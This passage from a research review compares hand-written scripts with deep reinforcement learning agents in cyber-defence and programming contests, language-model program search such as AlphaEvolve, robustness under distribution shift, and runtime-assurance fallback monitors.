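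The audit of CAGE 4 applies the same criticism to a contest. Only three copies of KEEP were trained for 2,000 updates, and their final scores differed by up to 126.7 points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the training method's average score therefore runs from about −407 to −77. PUNCH Cyber's script scored −142.72, well inside that interval, so the three runs cannot show whether the method is better or worse than the script on average.

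Although a script has no training seed, another programmer might implement the same idea better or worse. PUNCH Cyber's two versions differ by 24.5 points, which is nearly three standard errors if scripts' scores vary as much as KEEP's, so chance in the evaluation probably does not explain the difference.

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep RL to security and found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs or the variation between them.

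### Could these effects add up to 970 points?

PUNCH Cyber's better script beat the team's PPO agent by 970 points. Rice and colleagues' measurements suggest roughly how much each effect could contribute.

| Effect | Size in points | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Restore orders sent to busy defenders | up to 301 | Copies of KEEP trained without the busy check |
| Taking the most probable action instead of sampling | 365 | The released KEEP |
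| Standard error of a 100-episode average | 134 | A team that does nothing |
| Training seed, after 2,000 updates | up to 127 | Copies of KEEP |
| Training seed, after 100 updates | up to 1,325 | Copies of KEEP |
| Stopping after 100 updates instead of 400 | 970 to 2,382 | Copies of KEEP |

The restore charge alone could in principle explain the 970-point gap, since five defenders that ordered a restore at every step would lose 2,500 points per episode. But the PPO agent presumably faced the charge in training too, so it had a reason to order fewer restores, and the most that Rice and colleagues recorded any learned agent losing this way is 301 points. Always taking the most probable action could bring the explained total to 666 points, if PUNCH Cyber's agent did this and lost as much by it as KEEP did. Noise cannot plausibly explain the rest of the gap. Even if scores varied as much as the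 very erratic scores of a team that does nothing, 970 points would be about seven standard errors. Scoring and evaluation might therefore explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Too little training could explain the whole gap. All four copies of KEEP scored worse than PUNCH Cyber's PPO agent after 100 updates (500 episodes), and all four scored better after 200. PUNCH Cyber may have stopped training too early, though it does not report how long it trained the agent. If it stopped because of the contest's closing date, the contest's design contributed to the gap, but the remedy would still be more training.

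### Opponents, deadlines and time limits

When every entry faces the same scripted attacker, as in CAGE 4, agents can learn to depend on details that the organisers chose arbitrarily. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in a fast version of CAGE 2 in which the defender moves first. These defenders averaged −17.2 with that turn order, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first lost only about five points when the order was reversed. Changing the turn order after training could have changed the ranking without making the task more realistic.

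In a league, the ranking depends less on any one opponent. In the Planet Wars contest, for example, each entry played 1,200 games, according to *GECCO 2025 Results*. But the ranking still depends on who enters, as RAISocketAI's losses to weaker microRTS opponents showed.

Short deadlines favour whatever improves fastest, which is often a script. CAGE 4 teams had 80 days from release to closing. McFadden and colleagues compared four PPO settings in the fast version of CAGE 2. After 2.5 million steps, two had levelled off and the other two were still improving, so a later deadline could have produced a different order. The order did change among the copies of KEEP, where those trained without the busy check led only at first.

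Limits on computation mainly hurt search and large networks, as in microRTS. In CAGE 4, the simulator itself used part of each entry's three hours. According to a report on its public issue tracker, collecting the data for the rewards takes most of the time in each step.

### Baselines, working hours and surprising results

Organisers and researchers choose which script or agent a new method has to beat. The restore-only script in CAGE 2 was easy to beat. Qu, He and colleagues compared HC-MARL, their masked CAGE 4 system, with H-MARL Meta rather than the stronger H-MARL Expert, which had scored better than HC-MARL.

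Choosing actions at random can be a strong baseline if the designers have made the actions powerful enough. McFadden and colleagues found this in a task where an agent disguises malware. In 15 of the 66 papers they reviewed, the researchers had not clearly shown that training added anything to what the available actions could already do.

Eligibility rules can exclude hand-written heuristics however well they score. According to the AICA Challenge's *Results*, a successful entry had to use machine learning, so a pure script could not win.

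Contests rarely record how many hours people worked. PUNCH Cyber does not say how long it spent on its scripts or its PPO agent, and extra hours can greatly improve a learned entry. When Henderson and colleagues trained PPO to control a simulated hopping robot, it scored 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. A team that had time to try only the larger network would have concluded that PPO could not do the task.

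Faults in a training program can also go unnoticed. KEEP's released training program generates 25 episodes per update but trains on only five of them. When Rice and colleagues corrected this and kept the amount of experience the same, one copy of KEEP improved by 62 points and another did not measurably change. A programmer watching a script play would probably notice a similar mistake much sooner.

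Selective reporting adds another bias. AICA Challenge's *Scoreboard* shows only the three best scores for each team and scenario. In CAGE 4, TTCP asked teams that submitted the same agent twice to remove one of the results, so a team could keep the better one. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the better of two runs of the same agent averages 3.6 points above its true score, and the best of ten averages 9.7 points above. These gains are too small to close the gap between PUNCH Cyber's better script and KEEP, but they could easily decide first place.

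People also choose which contests to write about, and a simple rule that beats deep RL makes a better story than a learned agent that wins as expected. MIT Technology Review's article on SAIDA is an example. Such cases can show that scripts sometimes win and help explain why, but they can't show how often this happens.

### A protocol for a fair contest

Most of these problems are avoidable. Organisers who want to compare scripts with learned agents could do the following:

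1. Publish every reward and charge, and calculate the score in their own code. The CAGE 4 evaluation program adds up the rewards that each entry's wrapper returns, so an entry could change its own score.
2. Give every entry the same information, including whether a defender is busy, and report an error whenever the simulator discards an order.
3. Audit the simulator with at least one script and one trained agent before freezing it. The developers of *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task for AI agents, did this in rounds and decided beforehand when to stop. One condition was that no audit found an error that had probably changed a score. Repairs are harder after a contest. When a user reported that CAGE 4 tracked restore costs inconsistently, the maintainers said they would probably leave the code alone, because a change would make later agents impossible to compare with earlier ones.
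4. Include a strong script by someone who wants it to win, and a random policy with the same actions as the learned entries.
5. Test against several opponents, including some that no entrant has seen.
6. Ask teams to record their working hours and computing time, and encourage them to enter both a script and a learned agent, as PUNCH Cyber did. Repeat the contest unchanged a year later to see whether the deadline affected the order.
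7. Use a trial run to work out how many episodes are needed. Set the random seeds for both the simulator and the policies, state how trained policies choose their actions, and declare a tie when the scores are too close to separate.
8. Before drawing conclusions about a learning method, train at least five copies and report all of them. McFadden and colleagues recommend five as a minimum and 20 or more for stronger claims.
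9. Release the code, the trained networks and a log of every order and reward, so that other people can rescore the entries under different rules.

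## When a language model writes the script

Writing a good script takes many hours, and language models can now do much of this work. The result is still a script with rules that a person can read and edit, but a neural network trained on text wrote it.

### Propose, score, keep, revise

A language model can write a script in one go, but much of the best work so far uses a loop. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores any program. The system then repeats these steps:

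```
pick a good program from the database, and a few others as inspiration
ask the language model to change the program
run the changed program and score it
store it in the database with its score
```

For the parcel robot, the starting program could be the five-line script. The model might propose charging at 40% battery when no parcels are waiting, and the simulator would run the new script for 100 days. If the average return rose from 40 to 42, later proposals would probably build on this version. A proposal that let the battery run flat would score low, and later proposals would be unlikely to build on it, so the model can suggest many bad ideas without ruining the result.

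| | Deep RL with PPO | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Many network weights, each by a little | A few lines of code, or the whole plan |
| Feedback | An estimated advantage for each decision | Usually a score for the whole program |
| Result | A trained network | Readable code |
| Prior knowledge | Mainly the choice of observations, actions and reward | The starting program, the instructions and what the model learned from text |

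Program search can work with relatively few candidates. *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) reports that searching for a rule to assign virtual machines to servers took 200 to 300 rounds of about two minutes each, or 7 to 10 hours in all. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from stronger language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions from a small one.

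The search does not necessarily need less simulation than training, though. If each of 300 programs played 100 CAGE 4 episodes of 500 steps, the search would use 15 million steps, while the longest KEEP runs trained on about 5 million. The search can save steps by testing each program on a few episodes first and dropping the worst.

Like the search that tuned the walking robots' oscillators, the loop uses only total scores, so delayed rewards cause little trouble. For the same reason, it would respond to CAGE 4's unlisted penalty for restore orders. But if the score rewarded the wrong behavior, the loop would favor that behavior, just as a deep RL agent does.

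The two methods can also be combined. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve the language model that proposes the programs, and its system outperformed FunSearch.

### Past Hash Code problems

Hash Code was a Google contest in which teams had four hours to find good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly, such as assigning rides to self-driving cars. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) applied FunSearch to all eight online qualification rounds, from 2015 to 2022.

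The researchers wrote most of each program themselves. Their code read the input and built a solution greedily, taking the highest-scoring option at each step. The language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote only the function that scored the options. In one case the starting function gave every option a score of 1, so it didn't favor any of them.

None of the starting programs reached the top 1% of teams. With the evolved functions, they reached it in all eight rounds and beat the best human team in five. After two hours of search, which covered about 10,500 programs on average, the scores would have qualified for the final in six of the eight rounds.

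These wins did not happen in live competition, as one of Hash Code's creators points out in *Hash Code* on pnote.eu. The search could also specialise in the exact inputs used for scoring. The contest allowed this because teams could see the inputs and submitted only their answers. But a defender or a delivery robot has to handle situations nobody has seen.

The language model might have seen solutions to these old problems in training. Veličković and colleagues reply that the model had to write a function that fit into their unpublished code. They add that most of the best functions took a chain of at least 10 to 30 improvements, which does not look like recall. Their method also helped on a variant of an AtCoder problem that appeared after the model's release.

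Akiba, a researcher at the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes using program search to improve code his team had written by hand for the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, which the team won.

### A four-term rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is the most direct comparison with deep RL. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the remaining processor capacity is stranded. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The rule scores the machine as

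$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores, though it also considers other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

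The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. They count against machine B, where the job would leave 2 cores with 56 GB of memory, and much of that memory might then stay idle. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so C beats A. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) starts its own search, on a simpler packing problem, from a hand-written rule called Best Fit, which does the opposite and picks the fullest bin that still has room.

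AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using. It scored candidates in a simulator built from past workloads, and the researchers tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. After Google adopted the new rule throughout its data centres, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

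Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose this rule over a deep RL solution because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can check by hand how the rule will handle an unusual job, as in the table. The rule also cannot choose an unsuitable machine, because it ranks only those that Borg has already found suitable.

The paper gives no score for the deep RL solution, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or how much effort went into training it. The people who built the winner also reported the comparison, which is a common weakness in research papers.

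Google has continued to use the system. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, while similar work had taken people months. It also improved FM Logistic's delivery routes by 10.4% over an already heavily optimised solution. These are selected successes, and the post does not compare them with deep RL.

### Language models' bots in games

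In games, a script must also deal with opponents. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write bots for six games, including poker, tank battles and Core War, in which programs fight inside a virtual computer. Each tournament between two models lasted 15 rounds. Before each round, each model had up to 30 turns to study the logs and edit its code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model overall, but it won no rounds against a bot written by a human expert. Models often changed their bots without checking whether the change helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about one in five. AlphaEvolve's loop avoids this problem by scoring every program.

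Yang and colleagues also had models climb two ladders of human-written bots, 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. No model finished either ladder, but how far they got is unclear. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini did best, reaching rank 57 in RobotRumble and rank 260 in Core War. They also say the ranks run from weakest to strongest, which would place it near the top of both ladders. But they describe a substantial gap between the models and human experts, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models when the models played each other. The ranks may therefore run from strongest to weakest.

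All eight models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* offers some evidence that a search loop helps. Its language models evolve Core War programs against a growing set of earlier programs, and the strategies become more robust over the rounds. Jay Scott suspects that AI coding tools are behind the recent improvement in StarCraft bots, which also suggests that the defeat in CodeClash is out of date.

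Entrants in the Orak Game Agent Challenge 2025 built agents for four games, including Super Mario and StarCraft II, and a language model was supposed to make the decisions during play. To keep rule-based controllers from dominating, the organisers gave an agent zero for any game in which it used its language model too little, according to AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*. Three of the six prize-winning teams received at least one of these zeros. The announcement does not describe their methods, but the zeros suggest that even strong teams relied on ordinary code for some games.

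### From 21st place to first at AtCoder

The clearest record of progress comes from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. Its heuristic contests typically attract about 1,000 people, who have between four hours and two weeks to write a program for a new optimisation problem, such as planning routes or production. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 past contests into a test for AI. In a one-shot setting, the best model tested, o3, averaged 1,044 on AtCoder's performance scale, compared with 1,260 for human contestants.

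Models did better when they could revise their programs. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent generates many programs in parallel, tests them and develops the promising ones. ALE-Agent and a system from OpenAI have entered live contests.

| Contest | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 47, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st, among over 1,000 people |
| World Tour Finals, 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd |
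| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 58, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st, ahead of 804 people |
| World Tour Finals, 2026 | OpenAI | 1st |

Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports the 21st-place finish. In the 2025 final, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, scored about 9.5% more than OpenAI's model, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

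In December's four-hour contest, programs had to plan 500 steps of building and upgrading machines that produce apples or other machines. Sakana AI says ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to two language models, at a total cost of about $1,300. The agent's program first built a plan greedily, valuing machines that were not yet running as if they were, then improved it by *simulated annealing*, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Some of these changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which the problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had not anticipated. Nochide thought people were still better at the greedy part but could not match the agent's amount of trial and error.

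ALE-Agent won one contest, but its results over several contests gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among active users.

OpenAI's win in 2026 was more decisive. The organisers had picked a problem designed to help people, but Psyho said that the system "completely demolished human competitors", according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. The final ranking used different inputs from the provisional ranking, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), so a program tuned to the earlier inputs would have gained little. The next day, OpenAI also won the separate division for problems with exact solutions. According to The Decoder, its system there was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small supporting program and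 no internet access.

### Whose knowledge is it?

These results weaken the idea that scripts win because people write them. ALE-Agent beat the people who entered December's contest, and AlphaEvolve improved on rules that Google's engineers had written. In one important calculation used to train Google's models, AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing the work into blocks made the code 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, including on cases that weren't used in the search.

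The case for compact, structured policies is also stronger, mostly because of the data-centre rule, which has four terms and which Google says performed better than deep RL. The Hash Code and AtCoder results are weaker evidence for such policies, because they compare programs with other programs. Many AtCoder entries also search for a plan using a known model of the task, so they resemble the Pommerman winners more than PUNCH Cyber's loop.

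Arguably, the knowledge still comes from people. Language models learn from human code and explanations, and people often add more. Veličković and colleagues wrote the greedy programs, and Imajuku and colleagues put expert advice on simulated annealing and other standard techniques into ALE-Agent's instructions. Brooks, who wanted to count all the human effort behind a solution, would presumably count this too. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models, as we would expect if much of the knowledge comes from the model, though stronger models may also reason better.

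This reply correctly explains where the search starts, but not everything it finds. ALE-Agent may have learned about simulated annealing from human text, but it still had to discover which changes worked on a new problem. In the ten-choice lock example, the agent gets some of the choices from text and finds the rest by trial and error.

Researchers could measure how much the text contributes by running the same search twice, once with the original code and once with every meaningful name and comment replaced by an arbitrary label. The simulator would score both versions in the same way, but the second would be harder for the model to connect with its training data. The Hash Code prompts removed some of the text by leaving out the problem descriptions, but the code still contained words such as "project", "role" and "skill".

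## What the record implies for deploying learned agents

Contests usually test agents under conditions that developers could study beforehand. In real use, companies add machines to their networks, customers change their habits and attackers try new methods. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the conditions an agent was trained or designed for and those it meets in use. Distribution shift can hurt both scripts and learned agents, and a contest score is a poor guide to how much worse either would perform.

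### The same network with the names swapped

Wolk and colleagues took the six learned agents they had entered in CAGE 2 and tested them on three altered networks without retraining. In the first, four user machines swapped names, which changed each one's operating system and the routes leading from it. In the second, two enterprise servers swapped names. The third kept every machine as it was but gave the attacker extra routes from user machines to the enterprise servers. These are the total scores against the two active attackers:

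| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry, a vote among 37 PPO policies | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Single tuned PPO policy | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Weakest entry, hierarchical PPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |
| Restore-only script | −658.4 | within a few percent | within a few percent | within a few percent |

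The swaps hurt performance so much because each position in the agents' observations stands for one particular machine. The agents had also learned which decoy to set up on which server, and a decoy works only with the right operating system. Wolk and colleagues consider the third network the most realistic test, since a company usually knows what its machines are but may not know every route between them. On that network, the worst-affected agent lost 43% more than before.

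The restore-only script was the steadiest defender but by far the worst. Even the weakest learned agent, on its worst network, lost less than half as much.

Changing the attacker had a similar effect. Wolk and colleagues let Meander attack machines it had already taken, which wastes some of its turns. In games of 100 steps, the script's score improved from −192.62 to −175.22, while five of the six learned agents did worse. The best entry fell from −19.45 to −26.83, a large relative drop, but it still scored far better than the script.

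Better observations can prevent some of these losses. Two graph-based agents from King and colleagues scored only slightly lower with one extra machine on the CAGE 2 network. But both agents had difficulty defending the network when the researchers added eight user machines.

### A more damaging attacker

For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues wrote a more damaging attacker called Wrecker. It gains full control of machines faster than the standard attacker, then spends more of its turns on disruption. It also tends to return to machines it already controls. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

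Most of KEEP's additional loss came from Wrecker's preference for machines it already controls. KEEP scored −316.62 against a version with the same fast moves but the standard random choice of machine, so about 86% of the additional loss appeared only when the attacker also had that preference.

Failure to generalise can explain only part of this fall, because a more damaging attacker would hurt any defender. When Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker with three different seeds, the average gains were only 26, 72 and 109 points. This training should have helped more if unfamiliarity were the main problem, although a longer run might have produced larger gains. A much better defence was possible, at least with perfect information, since a rule that read the simulator's true state and restored any machine the intruder held scored −274.88.

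Altering the attacker can also make it easier to defend against. KEEP scored between −98.52 and −165.87 against seven other variants, better than it did against the attacker it had trained with.

A determined opponent would look for the variants that do the most damage. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) used a language model to design attackers against learned defenders. Their attacker lowered KEEP's score from −202.34 to −2,083.68 and H-MARL Expert's from −132.63 to −849.85. The attacker is a written policy, so this is another case of a language model's script beating agents trained by deep RL.

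Nobody appears to have published a test of PUNCH Cyber's script, the best public script for CAGE 4, against Wrecker or the *Trident* attacker, so we do not know whether it would do better than KEEP against them. The closest evidence comes from another simple rule, which Rice and colleagues wrote as a control. It analyses a machine after one alert and restores it after a second alert or a confirmed malicious file. They ran it against Wrecker only with a supervisor, a second rule that sees the true state and orders extra restores. When the supervisor waited for defenders to be free, the simple rule scored −372.64, compared with −427.96 for H-MARL Expert and −490.72 for KEEP.

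That result is mildly encouraging for scripts, but the supervisor may account for much of it. The ranking reversed when the supervisor did not wait, and the simple rule came last, partly because the simulator discarded many of the rule's own orders as well.

The hybrid H-MARL Expert, which has a hand-written master rule, stayed ahead of KEEP against both Wrecker and the *Trident* attacker. Against Wrecker, however, both agents' losses grew roughly sixfold.

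### Moving an agent to another simulator

A real network has a different layout and different attackers from a simulator, and it also gives the agent different information and commands. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) studied this problem by moving trained agents between simulators. Its agents attack networks rather than defend them, but they face the same difficulty.

Researchers trained a PPO attacker in a simulator called CyberWheel and ran it in two others without retraining. A hand-written translator converted each observation into the usual stages of an attack, such as finding a machine and breaking into it, and converted the agent's choices back into commands for the simulator in use. In some tests, a trained network also adjusted the translated observations to make them more alike across simulators.

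| Version of the agent | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translation and trained adjustment | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

In NetSecGame, the hand-written translation more than tripled the agent's win rate, but the agent still won less than half as often as in its original simulator. The trained adjustment reduced the gap between the two simulators from 52 points to 15, which Saika and colleagues count as a success, but it did so by making the agent worse in the original simulator. The agent's win rate in NetSecGame was no higher. A team deploying an agent should therefore judge it by its score in the new environment rather than by how far its score drops between environments.

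In CyberBattleSim, the agent's performance depended entirely on the adjustment, although that test had only 20 games. Without the adjustment, the same number meant different things in the two simulators, and the agent did nothing.

The comparison included a random attacker but no script, so it does not show whether scripts or learned agents transfer better. A script would need the same translation, since its rules also refer to particular observations and commands. Scripts have this problem in robotics too, where BARN's classical planners also did far worse on cardboard courses than in simulation.

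### One failure in 200 runs

Even an agent that keeps its high average score after deployment may be the wrong choice if its rare failures are expensive. Suppose a learned agent scores 10 points more than a script in an ordinary run, but one run in 200 ends in a failure that costs 5,000 points. The script never fails in this way. The learned agent's expected advantage per run is

$$10 - \frac{5{,}000}{200} = 10 - 25 = -15$$

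Failures lower the learned agent's expected score by 25 points per run, which puts it 15 points behind the script. The agent comes out ahead only if it fails less than once in 500 runs. These figures assume the script never fails. If it had the same kind of failure once in 1,000 runs, its expected score would drop by 5 points per run and its lead would shrink to 10.

A contest can easily miss such failures. With a failure rate of one in 200, the probability of seeing none in 100 episodes is

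$$\left(\tfrac{199}{200}\right)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

so the learned agent would probably win the contest by about 10 points. A tester needs 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 500, the tester needs about 1,500 runs without any failure, under the conditions of real use.

KEEP's results show how an average can hide this kind of risk. Rice and colleagues ran it four times on each of 100 simulated networks. The standard deviation of its scores was 36.5 points on the median network and 335.4 on the most erratic one. The owner of that network could not rely much on the average over all 100.

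### The case for a script, and its costs

A person can read a script before using it and work out how it will handle an unusual case. If the script fails, it usually fails the same way again, so a programmer can reproduce the fault, change a line and rerun the old cases. Retraining a network may fix one fault and introduce another. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule over a deep RL scheduler partly for reasons like these.

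However, somebody has to keep the script up to date. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the CAGE 2 winner's hand-written rules were specific to one scenario and would need manual changes for another. Scripts with more general rules need less upkeep. PUNCH Cyber's loop goes through a list of machines, so a new machine only needs to be added to the list. Learned agents with fixed inputs also need upkeep, through retraining.

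Scripts also have gaps. PUNCH Cyber's loop never blocks traffic, so it fails against attacks that only a firewall can stop. A learned agent could learn to block them, but only if its training included such attacks.

An opponent who can study a script may learn to evade it. In a zone with 16 healthy machines, PUNCH Cyber's loop checks each machine once every 32 steps, always in the same order. An attacker who worked out the order could take over a machine just after its check and keep it for about 30 steps. The contest's attacker chose machines at random, so the fixed order did no harm there. Checking the machines in a new random order each round would make the timing much harder to predict.

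Opponents can exploit a learned agent without being able to read its rules. The attacker in *Trident* did enormous damage to KEEP, even though KEEP picks its actions partly at random. An opponent doesn't need to understand a defender if it can test many attacks and keep the ones that work.

### Handing control to a script in time

A team can use a learned agent for ordinary decisions and keep a script for emergencies. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor checks the agent's proposed action and hands control to a verified script if a safety condition is about to fail.

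The monitor must act while the script can still prevent the failure. Let $S$ be the set of states from which the script can keep the system safe, whatever happens next. If $a_L$ is the learned agent's proposed action and $a_B$ is the script's, the switching rule is

$$a = \begin{cases} a_L & \text{if every state that } a_L \text{ could lead to is in } S \\ a_B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $S$, it stays there, because the monitor allows a learned action only if the result is certain to be in $S$, and the script never takes the system out of $S$. This holds however bad the learned agent is, so the team has to verify the monitor and the script but not the network.

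For the parcel robot, suppose each minute of driving uses 1% of the battery and takes the robot at most one minute further from the charger. Let $b$ be the battery percentage and $d$ the distance to the charger in minutes. If the team wants a 2% reserve, the safe states are those with $b \ge d + 2$. One more minute of work could lower $b$ by 1 and raise $d$ by 1, so the monitor allows it only if $b \ge d + 4$.

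At 20% battery and 15 minutes from the charger, the robot may continue. If a minute later it has 19% and is 16 minutes away, the monitor hands control to the script, which drives to the charger and arrives with 3%. Close to the charger, the learned agent could keep working at 10%, which the original five-line script would never allow. The monitor should return control to the learned agent only when the battery is well above the limit, or control may switch back and forth every minute.

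The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If another robot blocks the corridor for ten minutes, a reserve of 2% is too small. A larger reserve is safer, but the script then makes more of the decisions, and eventually the learned agent adds almost nothing. The monitor also doesn't prevent decisions that are safe but poor, such as leaving a parcel undelivered all day.

Network defence is a harder case, because the monitor often cannot tell whether the system is safe. The supervisor that Rice and colleagues tested resembles runtime assurance, though it comes with no guarantee. These are its results against Wrecker:

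| Use of the supervisor | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |
| Sends orders at once | −663.38 | −744.22 |
| Waits until the defender is free | −490.72 | −427.96 |

The supervisor greatly reduced the damage, but it could see exactly where the intruder was. In another test, a similar supervisor could send KEEP at most 77 orders per episode, without waiting for defenders to be free. With access to the true state, it improved KEEP's score to −874.27. With only the evidence that defenders can see, the score was −1,080.73, barely better than with no supervisor. Only 28% of its warnings concerned a machine the intruder then held, and it had no warning for more than half the time the intruder spent on machines.

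Against the standard attacker, this realistic supervisor lowered KEEP's score from −187.32 to −262.71. The one-point penalty for each restore order could account for nearly all of the drop. Still, an unreliable monitor would also harm a real company by repeatedly taking healthy machines away from their users.

The handover can also fail. When the first supervisor sent its orders at once, only 60.5% of them took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert. The simulator discarded almost all the others because defenders were busy. A real emergency script needs a way to interrupt actions the learned agent has started.

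### Balloons, stock and security teams

Rice and colleagues know of no network defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, so learned agents in this field are still at the research stage. Security teams already automate some responses with *playbooks*, hand-written procedures that can isolate or reinstall a machine when a known sign of attack appears, without waiting for a person.

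Training agents on realistic networks is slow. Wolk and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a single episode on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a million episodes run one after another would take 38 to 57 years. Running many copies at once would shorten this but cost more.

Learned control has succeeded in real use elsewhere. Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained in simulation to keep a balloon near a chosen location. In a 39-day flight test over the Pacific Ocean, the learned controller beat the hand-written one that Loon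 had been using.

This is stronger evidence than a simulated contest, because the learned agent operated in real winds and competed against a script that a company relied on. To prepare it for errors in the wind data, the researchers added random variation to the winds in training, much as the cube-lifting teams randomised friction and mass. The deployment was short because Alphabet closed Loon for business reasons, announcing the decision in January 2021.

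Loon's agent could not affect the wind, and the 2022 inventory agent that outperformed simple rules in real use could not affect customers' demand. In both cases, a team can test a new policy on years of past records before using it. Attackers respond to a defender, so a team cannot tell from past attacks what they would have done against a different one.

Such records help scripts too. Google's scheduler, for example, also handles demand that it does not control, and a four-term rule did better there than deep RL. Good records make a learned agent safer to try, but a team still has to compare it with the best script it can write.

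Without such records, a team can start by giving the learned agent decisions that do little harm when wrong. In network defence, analysing the wrong machine wastes a little time, while restoring the wrong one interrupts somebody's work. The agent could begin by choosing which machines to analyse, while the team still uses its existing playbooks to decide when to restore them.
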